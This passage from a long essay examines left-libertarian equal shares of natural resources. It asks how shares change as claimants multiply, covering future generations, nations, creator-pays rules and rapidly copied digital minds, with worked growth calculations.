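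If everyone gets the same amount, as Tideman proposes, shares can be recalculated from the headcount alone. Equalising opportunities, as Vallentyne prefers, also requires information about the newcomers' circumstances, because twenty people with serious illnesses would reduce other people's payments more than twenty healthy ones. In *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income*, Vallentyne finds that all but the most radical right-libertarian theories allow some charge on natural resources, but only some versions of libertarianism allow the proceeds to be paid out equally and unconditionally.

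Tideman and Vallentyne acknowledge that they have not settled whether an auction or some other market process should set the rent, what to do if more than one competitive price is possible, or whom owners should pay if their country has no government or a corrupt one.

### Farmers who cannot plan

A founder in the 90-unit example loses two-thirds of her free holding because other people arrived. She did nothing to cause it and may have had no warning. A fixed share would have protected her, and without one she has less reason to invest in her land.

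If she pays in rent, she can never owe it on more than her 9 units, however many more people come. She already pays on 6, so at constant land values her bill could rise from 0.30 a year to just under 0.45. She also gets some warning if the fund counts claimants annually, because most of next year's new adults are already at school.

But newcomers may bid up the price of her site. If it reaches 18 units, the most she could owe doubles to 0.90. She might also earn more from the land, or she might be an elderly widow who doesn't want to sell and has no cash to pay. The fund could let her postpone payment until she dies and then collect it from her estate. People who bought land at full price before the rule existed have a stronger complaint, because they already paid the previous owner for what the fund now charges them for. Later buyers would offer less for land that carried the charge.

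These measures work reasonably well when growth is gradual. They would help much less an owner whose bill rose by half within a month, and she might fairly ask for a period of notice. Any such delay disadvantages the newcomers.

### Putting a price on bare ground

Recalculating equal shares requires a current value for the pool as well as a current headcount. In his essay for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Mack calls constant changes in both the people and the resources "massively inconvenient facts", but argues that the valuation is doubtful even without them. If people believe that a hill contains a ton of coal, the right to extract it has a price. That price depends on the costs of digging, processing and transport, and on everything people expect to do with the coal, so it is hard to say how much of the price comes from the coal as nature left it.

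Mack also objects to auctions. People who are good at predicting what a resource will be worth would end up with more valuable shares than others, which seems no fairer than rewarding whoever gets there first. If the community announced that it would tax away their gains, they would have less reason to find out what resources will be worth.

Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack*, agrees that the value of a resource depends on what people can do with it, which is why a beautiful beachfront is worth more than an ugly one. He still prefers competitive value as the measure and believes Hong Kong taxes landowners on that basis.

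Kirkpatrick (2023), in *United by Nature*, describes three ways assessors already separate the value of land from the value of what stands on it. They look at the prices of similar empty plots nearby, subtract the cost of reproducing the buildings from the property's price, or compare many sales statistically to see how prices vary with features of the land. If a house and its plot would sell for £300,000, and building an equivalent house would cost £220,000, the plot is worth about £80,000. If an empty plot next door sold for £85,000, that would support the estimate.

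These methods are most reliable where similar plots change hands often, and much less useful for valuing the only large deposit of a rare metal. Regular revaluation reduces the advantage of good guessers, because someone who foresaw a rise in value pays more rent once it happens, but it also adds to Mack's worry about discouraging discovery. A fund could pay prospectors for their work, just as it would let farmers keep the value of theirs. Mack is unsure whether these difficulties refute the right to an equal share or only show that no scheme to implement it is feasible. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, treats equal shares of monetary value as a practical rule that believers in equal shares should be ready to accept if nobody has a better one. That seems a fair standard, since governments already levy property taxes on imperfect valuations.

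### Mack's denial of an equal right

Mack's more basic objection is that nobody has a natural right to an equal share of raw materials, so there is nothing to recalculate. He puts the burden of proof on those who believe in such a right. Nearly everyone judges that killing, maiming or enslaving an innocent person wrongs that person, and this strongly supports self-ownership even without a theory. He finds no comparable judgements in favour of an equal right to land.

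He also rejects the arguments he has seen for such a right. If the right rests on a general principle that everyone should start out equal, the principle should also apply to people's bodies and talents, and people would then own parts of one another. In his early work, Steiner argued that nobody can act rightfully without already having title to every physical thing the action involves, so people must have had original titles to the earth. Mack replies that if this were true, a theory of how people first acquire things would be pointless.

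Vallentyne answers that every position on the proviso, including rejecting it, carries the same burden of justification, because one can always ask why it is the right one. He asks which principles people would endorse after long reflection and doesn't claim to have found a moral fact. He finds a limited requirement of equality plausible but admits that most people disagree. On this view, equal shares need no more justification than the alternatives, but Mack still has no reason to change his mind.

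Steiner's later argument from equal freedom is more ambitious, but its wording doesn't fit newcomers. He writes that an owner denies others a freedom they "previously had", and someone who arrives after the land is taken never had it. The 2009 paper avoids this problem in a note, where the test is what people would be free to use if nobody had acquired or retained too much. A newcomer would be free to walk across the farmer's field if the farmer did not keep her out, so the argument covers her too. But Vallentyne concedes in Liberty Matters that radical right-libertarianism and radical left-libertarianism are both compatible with the greatest equal freedom from interference. If he is right, an appeal to freedom alone cannot establish that the farmer owes the newcomer anything.

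A column from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that owners owe compensation but holds, like Nozick, that the benefits of private property nearly always provide it. Tideman and Vallentyne reply that people who justify an institution by its efficiency can claim at most its gains over the next most efficient institution, and that private property with rent payments might be almost as productive as private property without them.

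Some egalitarians also criticize equal shares. *Natural Resources* rejects four arguments for dividing the benefits of natural resources equally, and gives priority to securing the resources each person needs to meet basic rights. This priority could matter a great deal under recalculation, because an equal share might become too small to live on as the number of claimants grows.

Kirkpatrick tries to answer Mack from premises that a right-libertarian might accept. He begins with the idea that people who contribute more may claim more, so the difference between two people's claims to a thing should equal the difference between the amounts of value they added to it. Everyone's claims together should add up to the thing's whole value. Suppose thirty people, including the farmer, live near a farm worth 13 units, of which she created 4. She may then claim 4.3 units and each of the others 0.3.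 She keeps the 4 units she added, and all thirty share equally the 9 that nobody added. A similar principle leaves people with full ownership of themselves, because without a person, the value of that person's body and talents would not exist for others to claim.

Mack could still refuse the second premise. If land is unowned until someone takes it, there is no reason for anyone to have a claim to it beforehand, let alone for those claims to add up to its whole value. But anyone who accepts both premises for the founders must also accept them for later arrivals, since the founders did no more than the newcomers to create the bare land.

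## Deciding whom to count: the living, the unborn or groups

An equal share is the value of the resource pool divided by the number of claimants. The claimants could be everyone alive now or everyone who will ever live. A community could also give shares to groups, such as nations or generations, so that when a group grows, only its own members' shares shrink.

Each person's share can depend heavily on who is counted. Suppose ten people have a pool worth 90 units, and twenty more are born after all ten have died. If the ten count only the living, each may use 9 units, which leaves nothing for the twenty. If they count all thirty people, each may use 3. If they treat the two generations as groups with equal claims, each generation gets 45 units, which is 4.5 for each of the ten and 2.25 for each of the twenty.

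### Who can hold a right

Whether to count the unborn depends partly on what a right is. On the choice theory, which Steiner accepts, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so only a being that can make choices can hold one. *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* gives the example of a florist who promises you that he will deliver flowers to your friend. The friend benefits, but only you can release the florist from the promise, so the right is yours. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, and any being with interests may hold rights.

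The choice and interest theories disagree even about some of the living. Under the choice theory, young children have no rights because they can't yet make reasoned choices. This fits Steiner's early plan to pay each person a share on reaching adulthood. In a country where a quarter of the people are children, leaving them out makes each adult's share a third larger. The interest theory gives rights to children and many animals, but some of those rights, such as a right not to suffer, may not include a claim to an equal share of the pool.

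People who do not exist yet can't choose anything, so on the choice theory they have no rights now. Steiner and Vallentyne admit that this can be hard to accept. They imagine someone who sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. The victim has no rights when the bomber acts, but does have a right not to be killed when the bomb goes off, so it seems odd to say that the bomber wrongs nobody. Someone who burns all the oil today is in a similar position, except that no oil is left by the time the newcomer can claim any.

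On the interest theory, people who will definitely exist can have rights now, because present actions can affect their later interests. Steiner and Vallentyne know of no libertarian who accepts this theory. If rights protected only interests, others could force an adult to exercise or give up smoking for her own good, which would leave little of self-ownership. Vallentyne's compromise protects both choices and interests but puts choices first. If you refuse to let someone touch you, they may not do so, even for your benefit. If you have neither agreed nor refused, what others may do depends on your interests, so a bystander may push you out of the way of a lorry you haven't seen. Future people have neither agreed nor refused, so on this view they can have rights based on their interests. Steiner and Vallentyne assume for the sake of argument that future people have such rights.

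Burning oil quickly for a century would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people would be born. If their lives are worth living, the burning has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Herstein (2012) explains how this "nonidentity argument" seems to leave future people without rights on either theory, and explores whether their interests in the events that determined who would exist could still support some rights.

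How much this matters for equal shares depends on the wording of the rule. Steiner and Vallentyne's proviso restricts only use that "adversely affects" someone with less than an equal share, so the argument applies to it. They set the problem aside. A rule without that phrase could require only that each person have an equal share, whoever she turns out to be. She would then compare her share with other people's, so it would not matter that she would otherwise never have been born.

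### Generations that never meet

On the choice theory, the ten people in the opening example probably owe the twenty nothing, since none of the twenty exists while any of the ten can act. But if the two generations overlapped by one day and the first still held its 90 units, the twenty would have a claim to 60 of them. It is hard to see why one day should make so much difference. On the interest theory, or on Vallentyne's compromise, the overlap affects only when the first generation must hand over the 60 units.

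People who never live at the same time also cannot cooperate or trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives this as a reason why justice may seem not to apply between them. The lack of cooperation is a better reason to doubt that they owe each other a share of what they produce than to deny them a share of the land. Left-libertarians hold that two people on separate islands who never trade still have equal claims to natural resources, which nobody made.

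One could also protect future people without giving them rights. *Justice and Future Generations* defends a duty of justice that the living have "with regard to" future generations but do not owe to them. If the living owe this duty to one another, though, the choice theory lets them waive it. Ten people who all wanted to burn more oil could release each other from it.

Part of the case for counting only the living is that they are the ones who have to agree on a rule. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* adds an option to Steiner's story of a meeting to divide some apples, which is to give equal shares to those present and nothing to latecomers. The reviewer jokes that this option wins by acclamation every time. No doubt it would, but a meeting of landlords would also vote to leave out tenants. The vote shows what the people in the room want, which is poor evidence of what they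 owe to anyone outside it.

Recalculation counts each newcomer on arrival, which is soon enough for land but may be too late for oil. If the ten have burned 80 of their 90 units, only 10 remain when the next twenty arrive, and the ten may have nothing else to compensate them with.

### Half or a third

Even those who agree to count the unborn disagree about how to do it. In Steiner and Vallentyne's example, a first generation of ten people uses up half the value of all natural resources and leaves nothing to make up for it, and the second and final generation has twenty people. They report that in 2001 Gosseries tentatively accepted this as just, on the view that justice holds between generations as collectives. On that view, each generation may use an equal share, such as half if there are two generations or a third if there are three, however many members it has.

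Steiner and Vallentyne reply that justice holds between individuals. If a generation of ten is followed by one of twenty, each of the thirty people may use one thirtieth, so the first ten may use a third between them. I think their argument is stronger, because the collective rule, which gives each generation an equal share, leaves each member of the larger generation with half as much as each member of the smaller one, and nobody chose which generation to be born into.

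The collective rule also depends on where one generation ends and the next begins. Suppose ten of the twenty later people are born thirty years before the other ten, and someone counts them as separate generations. There are now three groups, so the first ten people may use 30 of the 90 units instead of 45, although the population is the same. However, the collective rule requires less information. The first generation needs to know how many generations will follow, but not how large they will be, and it loses nothing if its descendants have big families.

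Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, starts from a rule that gives the same shares as counting individuals. A generation sets aside half of the world's natural resources for the next if it expects the next to be the same size, two-thirds if twice as large, and three-quarters if three times as large. Ten people who expected twenty successors would therefore leave 60 of their 90 units, as Steiner and Vallentyne require.

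### An unknown number of people

Steiner and Vallentyne can give each person one thirtieth only because they assume that everyone knows there will be thirty people. In general, if the pool is worth V and N people will ever live, each may use up V/N. With 90 units and ten people in each generation, each person's share is 0.09 units if there are a hundred generations (1,000 people) and 0.0009 units if there are ten thousand (100,000 people).

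If there is no limit to N, any positive share would eventually exhaust the pool. At 0.01 units each, the pool runs out after 9,000 people, and a smaller share only postpones this. Only a share of zero could be given to everyone. Each generation would then have to leave the oil in the ground for successors who could not use it either. Gosseries describes a similar problem for utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. If each generation has to save for an indefinite number of later ones, the sacrifice may never end and may benefit no one.

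If the total number of people is finite but unknown, the living may use too much or too little. Suppose the ten expect twenty successors and use 3 units each, but 990 people follow. The latecomers then have 60 units between them, or about 0.06 each. If the ten instead prepare for 990 successors, they use only 0.09 units each, and if just twenty people follow, each of them has about 4.5 units, about fifty times as much as each of the ten used.

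Mazor (2022), in *On environmental justice, Part II*, considers dividing rights to the natural world equally among all present and future people. To the objection that nobody knows how many there will be, Mazor replies that people sometimes leave estates to unborn grandchildren, and whoever divides the estate makes an educated guess at their number. Mazor concedes that the natural world is a far harder case. The number of grandchildren is settled within a lifetime or so, and someone can then correct the guess, but nobody can say when the last person will be born.

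Equal division can also produce harsh results when the number of claimants is known but very large. Mazor imagines poor Americans in 1900 who could mine an unremarkable canyon that would otherwise last a thousand years. If mining is worth more than the view, strict equal division lets them mine but makes them share the proceeds with everyone who comes later, so they keep only a tiny fraction. Many of those later people are much richer than they are. Mazor therefore allows departures from equal shares to relieve disadvantage.

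### Rates instead of totals

Luper-Foy finds that a rule requiring each generation to provide only for the next, whose size it can at least estimate, fails even if the population never grows. The first generation uses half of a pool of 100 units and leaves 50, the second uses 25, the third 12.5, and the tenth about 0.1. Each generation follows the rule, but the early ones live and raise children at a standard that later ones can't match.

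Under Luper-Foy's replacement rule, a generation may consume, pollute and have children at a given rate only if its best guess is that every later generation could do the same. People could catch as many fish as the sea replaces, and could use iron if they recycled it. They could apply the rule without knowing how many generations will follow. But no rate of burning oil could continue forever, so Luper-Foy would phase out most burning and allow exceptions, for instance where it is essential to discovering renewable fuels.

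The rule also assumes that each generation stays below a certain size. If the sea yields 100 tonnes of fish a year, ten people can take 10 tonnes each for as long as the fish last. If the population doubles every generation, the catch per person halves each time, however carefully people fish. Luper-Foy accepts this and makes limits on reproduction part of the rule. Defining shares as a rate of use removes the need to know how many people will ever live, but the size of each share still depends on how many are alive at once.

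People can benefit from sharing some resources without using them up. In another of Mazor's examples, Bea lives after Al has died, and their only resource is a canyon. Seeing it unmined is worth 500 gold nuggets to each of them, and mining it would yield 1,500. Al can enjoy the view before mining, so mining produces a total worth 2,000, and equal division lets him mine if he leaves Bea 1,000. If four people come after Al, one at a time, mining and dividing equally would give each of the five the equivalent of 400, while leaving the canyon alone would give each a view worth 500. Adding people to the count therefore changes whether Al may mine as well as how much he must leave.

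Steiner and Vallentyne speculate that people today may use more than their share of natural resources on average and still leave later people with opportunities at least as good, because they also leave knowledge and technology. Knowledge is especially useful when the number of successors is unknown, since a thousand people can use a method of purifying water as easily as ten can, provided they have enough water.

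### Nations that grow at different speeds

Giving shares to nations could remove the need to forecast the world's population. If each nation's share were fixed, a nation whose population doubled would halve its own members' shares without changing anyone else's.

In *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, Tideman would share rent "among the living", so a nation's share depends on its current population. He would also require each nation to leave future generations opportunities no less valuable than today's. This sharing rule alone would give a nation with a fast-growing population a larger part of the world's rent every year. Tideman would therefore apply the creator-pays rule to nations, making those with above-average population growth compensate those with below-average growth.

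Suppose two nations, each with ten people, split 100 units of rent a year equally, so each nation gets 50. One nation then doubles to twenty people while the other stays at ten. Dividing the rent equally among all thirty people gives the larger nation about 66.7 units and the smaller about 33.3, which is 16.7 less than before. Tideman would charge the larger nation only for the net cost of its growth, because a bigger population also produces more books, software and inventions. The charge would be 10 units a year if these were worth 6.7 to the smaller nation, and the full 16.7 if they were worth nothing. In the second case each nation would again have 50 units, as under fixed shares, or 2.5 per person in the larger nation and 5 per person in the smaller.

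If both nations' populations doubled, neither would pay, since neither had grown faster than average, and everyone would have 2.5. The charge protects nations from one another's growth but does not stop shares from shrinking when all nations grow at the same rate.

Per capita emission budgets can fix national shares more directly. Governments would agree on how much more carbon dioxide the world may emit and divide it among countries by their populations in a base year. The German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed this in 2009, with 2010 as the base year. Two countries of 10 million people might each receive a billion tonnes, or 100 tonnes per person. If one later grew to 20 million, its original budget would amount to 50 tonnes per person, and the other country's budget would not change.

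With a base year, no government can gain a larger budget by encouraging births, and every government knows its total in advance. But a base year favours countries whose populations have already stopped growing. A country with many young people will go on growing for decades even if each couple has only two children, because so many people have not yet reached childbearing age. And someone who moves abroad leaves her part of the budget behind unless the treaty moves it with her. Both problems are versions of Steiner and Vallentyne's objection to dividing by generation. Sharing by country is easier to administer, but a child's share then depends on how many children her compatriots have.

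### Copies of the same mind

Even counting the living is difficult with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. Suppose ten digital minds share 100 units equally and one of them makes ten copies of itself. If every copy is a claimant, there are twenty shares of 5 units, and the mind and its copies together hold 55 units, up from 10. If the original and its copies are one claimant, the other nine minds keep 10 units each, and the eleven instances split the remaining 10, about 0.9 each.

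There is a good case for counting each running copy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively suggest that running the same conscious program twice produces "twice as much" experience, and that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. The two theories of rights, which disagree about the unborn, agree here because each running copy can make its own choices and has its own interests, including an interest in staying switched on. A copy that has been stored but not started is more like a future person.

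Bostrom and Shulman also give a reason for treating copies as a group. The law holds a person responsible for what she did years ago, even though she may have changed a lot since. Two copies made this morning may be more alike than she and her past self are, so they might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, those who did might have to share their voting power with their copies. A voter who made ten copies would then share a single vote with them, so nobody could win an election by making more voters. This rule does not require anyone to deny that the copies are persons. Bostrom and Shulman point out that beings of equal moral status need not always have equal legal powers, and that either the principle of one person, one vote or the mass production of minds will have to be limited.

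Applied to natural resources, the same idea would give the original and its copies a single share. The split is harder to defend here than in an election, because an eleventh of a vote still counts toward the result, but an eleventh of a resource share may not pay for the electricity a copy needs to keep running. A copy that remembers deciding to make copies, knowing they would have to split the share, might have less to complain about than a child in a large family. That argument does not apply if a company made the copies without asking the original.

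Rapid replacement of digital minds would complicate the count further. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might often delete digital minds and replace them with newer ones. If a company ran ten at a time and replaced all of them every day, only ten would exist on any date, but 3,650 would have existed by the end of the year. Each would receive one day's rent on a share if resources were shared among the living, but would have as large a claim as a person who lives to ninety if they were shared among everyone who ever lives.

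Copies also stop being identical once they have different experiences. If every sufficiently different mind received a new share, owners would have a reason to edit each copy just enough to qualify. Officials could instead trace every copy to its original and give copies no new shares, which would be harder to cheat. But two copies that had lived apart for a century, with different friends and work, would still have to split one share.

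## Calculating how quickly shares shrink as claimants multiply

If every running copy of a digital mind counts as a claimant, the number of claimants could double many times within a human lifetime. Even slow growth eventually makes an equal share very small, and a short formula gives the date when a share will shrink to a given size. The formulas and worked examples below are original calculations, not published forecasts.

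### Ten doublings

Suppose a pool worth V stays the same size, N₀ claimants share it equally at the start, and their number grows at a constant rate g. After t years there are N₀e^(gt) claimants, where e is the constant 2.718, so each has a share of

s(t) = V/(N₀e^(gt)).

Let c be the subsistence level, meaning the smallest share a claimant could live on without any other income. The share falls to c when there are V/c claimants, which happens at

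t = (1/g) ln(V/(cN₀)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction in brackets is the first claimants' share divided by what they need to survive.

If 1,000 claimants share a pool of 1,000,000 units equally, each starts with 1,000 units. If each needs 1 unit to subsist, the population can double almost ten times before shares fall to that level, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. This takes about 500 years if the population doubles every 50 years (growth of about 1.4 per cent a year) and about ten months if it doubles every month.

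In both cases, once shares have fallen to twice the subsistence level, one more doubling of the population will bring them down to it. The slow population then has 50 years to change its rules, and the fast one has a month. If a fund counted the fast population once a year, shares would already have fallen to about a quarter of a unit by the first count.

The formula holds V constant, which makes the most sense if V measures something physical, such as energy. The pool's value in money would probably rise as more claimants bid for it, but the price of what they need to live on would rise too.

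### The same growth under each rule

The two rules divide the million units very differently as the population grows. In the table, the fixed shares belong to the first 1,000 claimants, none of whom dies or gives anything away.

| Doublings | Claimants | Recalculated share, in units | Claimants without a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 31.25 | 96.9% |
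| 10 | 1,024,000 | 0.98 | 99.9% |
| 11 | 2,048,000 | 0.49 | 99.95% |

Under the fixed rule, new arrivals receive nothing, even in the first month, when there is plenty for everyone. If shares are recalculated, new arrivals receive enough to live on until the number of claimants has doubled nearly ten times, after which everyone's share falls below subsistence at the same time.

After eleven doublings, a million units could still keep a million of the two million claimants alive. If nobody had any other income, the fixed rule would keep only 1,000 alive, giving them far more than they need. Recalculation would give everyone too little to survive. A guaranteed minimum share would save more people, but someone would have to decide who receives one.

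Claimants would die or stop running once their shares became too small to live on, so shares would not actually reach zero. The formula gives the date by which growth must stop, unless claimants find other income or learn to live on less.

### Two billion times as much

Multiplying the pool by k postpones that date by only log₂k doublings in the number of claimants, so a pool twice as large lasts for just one more doubling.

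The sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the earth. If the pool consisted of energy, and claimants went from using only what reaches the earth to using all of it, their number could double about 31 more times before shares fell to subsistence. A population that doubles every 50 years would reach subsistence after about 2,040 years instead of 500, and one that doubles every month would reach it in under three and a half years. Bostrom and Shulman expect rapidly growing populations of robots and digital minds to make unclaimed resources in space much more important. Those resources could support enormously more claimants, but they would keep shares above subsistence for only a few years if the population doubled every month.

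Slower growth helps much more than a larger pool. Halving the growth rate doubles the time available, which adds 500 years in the slow case. The pool would have to be a thousand times as large to add the same 500 years.

### A pool that grows as well

Claimants could also keep adding to the pool by spreading into space. If they travel outwards in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time. Suppose resources are spread evenly through that volume, so that the pool is at³ for some constant a. Each share is then

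s(t) = at³/(N₀e^(gt)).

The pool grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after 100 years but only 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The number of claimants keeps growing at g. Shares therefore rise while 3/t is greater than g, peak at t = 3/g, and then fall towards zero. Faster ships would make the peak higher but would not delay it, because speed affects only a.

If the number of claimants doubles every 50 years, each share peaks after about 216 years. It falls to 40 per cent of its peak by twice the 216 years, and to less than a tenth of one per cent of its peak by five times the 216 years.

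If the population doubles every month, the formula gives a peak at 4.3 months. By then, even light would have travelled less than a tenth of the way to the nearest star, so the assumption that resources are evenly spread does not hold. A population growing that fast would have to live on the resources of the solar system.

### Adults from the first day

Human populations have rarely doubled in less than about twenty years, partly because children take so long to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom explain that digital minds could multiply much faster, because anyone with a spare computer can copy software exactly and quickly, and a copy of an adult mind is already an adult. A copy could start making its own copies within hours. The supply of computers can also grow quickly, because it pays to build more as long as their output covers the cost of making them. Population changes that would take humans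 several centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

Shulman and Bostrom think growth might even be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the last, ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of ten. Mathematically, infinitely many more would fit into the next three and a half years. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow the growth.

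They compare this with a world in which people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They argue that societies would probably restrict reproduction, because welfare systems would otherwise soon go bankrupt. This assumes that some people would create huge numbers of children they couldn't support, but very few such people would be enough. If 999 of the first 1,000 claimants never reproduced and the remaining one founded a line that doubled every month, shares would reach subsistence in 20 months instead of ten. There would be little sign of trouble for the first ten months, since the number of claimants would only have doubled by then.

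Dilution might seem slow to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, with enough hardware, these minds could think thousands of times faster than people. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience ten months as more than 800 years. But it would also need roughly a thousand times as much hardware as a mind running at human speed, which would raise its subsistence level enough to use up the whole margin in the example at the start.

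### Wages that only a machine can live on

Someone with little or no share can still live on wages, but Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to think wages might be too low. Suppose a digital mind costs $1 an hour to run and does work that sells for $20. Its owner makes $19 an hour, so it is worth running another. As more minds offer the same work, the price falls, and owners have no reason to stop adding minds until the price is close to $1. A person who needs $10 an hour to live on can't compete at that price, and neither can an older digital mind that costs $2 an hour to run.

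Shulman and Bostrom call this machine subsistence and think wages could fall towards it as natural resources become scarce. That would undercut Schmidtz's claim that latecomers fare well in a developed economy. A person born after the founders fixed their shares might have no land and no job that paid enough to live on, while the founders' heirs would own the land and energy that every new mind needed.

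A universal basic income is a common proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might have at least as strong a claim to it, and that there could quickly be too many of them for a government to pay. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind needs 1/120 as much energy as a human.

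Suppose a government spends $120 billion a year on a basic income for 10 million people. Each person gets $12,000, just enough to live on. Digital minds then qualify on equal terms, and the number of claimants starts to double every month. After one month the stipend is $6,000 a year, which is too little for a person to live on. A digital mind needs only $100 a year, so it can live on the same stipend for almost seven months after the doubling starts.

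Adjusting payments to need might not help the humans. The same $12,000 could keep one person or 120 digital minds alive for a year, so a government that wanted each dollar to do as much good as possible would give most of the money to the digital minds.

The $120 billion might grow, because digital workers could pay taxes. If each new mind paid in more than it took out, a larger population could mean a larger stipend. But wages at machine subsistence would leave almost nothing to tax, so the government would have to tax the owners of hardware and natural resources instead. The revenue from natural resources would depend on the same limited pool.

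Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a government would have to favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, restrict the reproduction of digital minds, or do some of each. Bostrom and Shulman add that with digital minds, a universal safety net requires rules on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run. The difference could be as large as that between ten months and 500 years.

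### More chips, not necessarily more claimants

Nobody knows whether any digital minds have claims now, or how many do. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree. Researchers can measure the hardware that such minds would need, and the supply is growing quickly.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the Epoch AI newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total capacity can grow at a different rate from quarterly additions. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI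 computing power tripled in 2025.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. If the number of claimants grew 4.6-fold every year, the example's ten doublings would take about four and a half years, compared with seven and a half at 2.5-fold growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware with a tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. On those trends, the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year and double ten times in just over two years. The paper uses this population, meaning the number of copies of a model that could work at once, to estimate research effort, and does not assume that each copy has a right to anything.

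Extra capacity may not produce more copies, because companies can use it to run larger models or to let existing copies think for longer. It can also be hard to count the minds a computer is running. In a simplified calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia chips reaches its best output when it serves about 870 users at once from a single model. Such a rack might be running 870 minds, one mind or none.

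The number of claimants could also jump without any new chips. If a court ruled that existing systems had rights to equal shares, everyone else's share would fall immediately.

If each copy did have a claim, digital minds would have enough for longer than people, because each would need fewer resources to run every year. With 25-fold annual growth in claimants, everyone's share of a constant pool would shrink 25-fold a year. A digital mind's needs would shrink tenfold a year, so its share would fall only 2.5-fold a year relative to those needs, while people's needs would stay the same. If shares started at a thousand times subsistence, digital minds would have enough for about seven and a half years and people for about two.

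### What could stop the doubling

Hardware would probably not stop the first ten doublings. Suppose each mind needs one H100, an Nvidia chip that costs about $25,000 and draws up to 700 watts, according to Epoch AI. About a million minds would need $26 billion in chips and 0.7 gigawatts of power. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The minds might not need new chips, since they could take over existing ones from other work.

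Ten more doublings would produce a billion minds, which would need about $26 trillion worth of chips and more than 700 gigawatts. According to an International Energy Agency report described in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), electricity supply is barely keeping up with AI data centres. The article puts the projected capacity of 93 large "AI factories" at around 50 gigawatts. At 700 watts each, that would run about 71 million minds, and the population would pass that number soon after its sixteenth doubling.

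Once minds filled all the chips, their number could double in a month only if factories made as many chips that month as were already running, or if each mind needed half as much hardware. New minds would also have to compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it about 3.4-fold, though it called its estimates highly uncertain.

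These limits could loosen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the computing power available for running models could grow 10,000-fold in a decade, enough for the number of running minds to double about 13 times even if each mind needed as much computing power as before. It also describes an industrial base in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots, so that a shortage of human workers no longer slows construction. Growth would then continue until natural resources limited it.

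Human population growth often slows because parents decide to have fewer children. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the firms and states that create digital minds may lack normal parental instincts, so this restraint might be missing.

A profit-seeking firm has a reason to stop creating minds when another would cost more than it earns, but recalculated shares could weaken that reason. Suppose a new mind costs $5,000 a year to run and can earn only $3,000, so no firm would create it for profit. If the mind also receives a share worth $4,000 a year, and the firm can collect it, the firm gains $2,000 a year. Firms would then have reason to keep making minds until the share fell to $2,000, so the payments would finance the dilution. A fixed share does not create this incentive, and a creator-pays rule would remove it by making the firm provide the $4,000.

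## Charging the cost of new claimants to those who create them

The creator-pays rule is older than the worry about firms multiplying digital minds for profit, and the simplest argument for it uses an example with just two people and 60 units.

### A deliberate third person

A and B hold 30 units each. A then deliberately creates a third person, C, who for simplicity appears as an adult. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that B keeps 30 and that C also has a right to 30, so A must give all 30 of his units to C. If natural forces had made C's appearance inevitable, each of the three would have had a right to 20.

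They reach this result by comparing creating a person to spending one's share. Someone who spends their share does not get a second one, and likewise A cannot create C and then demand that the 60 units be redivided into three shares of 20. B had a right to an initial share of 30, which A's decision does not reduce, and C has done nothing to deserve less than B. C's share must therefore come from A's.

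The comparison is inexact because someone who spends 20 units on himself benefits from them, while the units that go to C benefit C, who has as good a claim as anyone. B can object to giving up resources because of A's decision, but not on the ground that A has taken more than half the pool for himself.

The rule is hard on parents. If A and B have one child together, they each give up 15 units, and the child has twice as much as either of them. A second child takes the rest of their shares, and a third leaves them 30 units in debt. Parents with savings could keep some land by handing over man-made goods instead.

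### Partly fixed, partly recalculated

Steiner and Vallentyne's theory combines fixed and recalculated shares. B's share does not change when somebody chooses to create a new person, but it is recalculated when people arrive whom nobody chose to create.

Suppose A creates C, and a fourth person, D, appears through natural forces. Only D changes the size of a share, which falls from 60/2 to 60/3, or 20 units. A owes C one share of that size, so B, C and D end up with 20 units each and A with nothing, whichever newcomer came first. The formula V/(n+m) still gives the size of a share, but m no longer counts people whom someone deliberately created.

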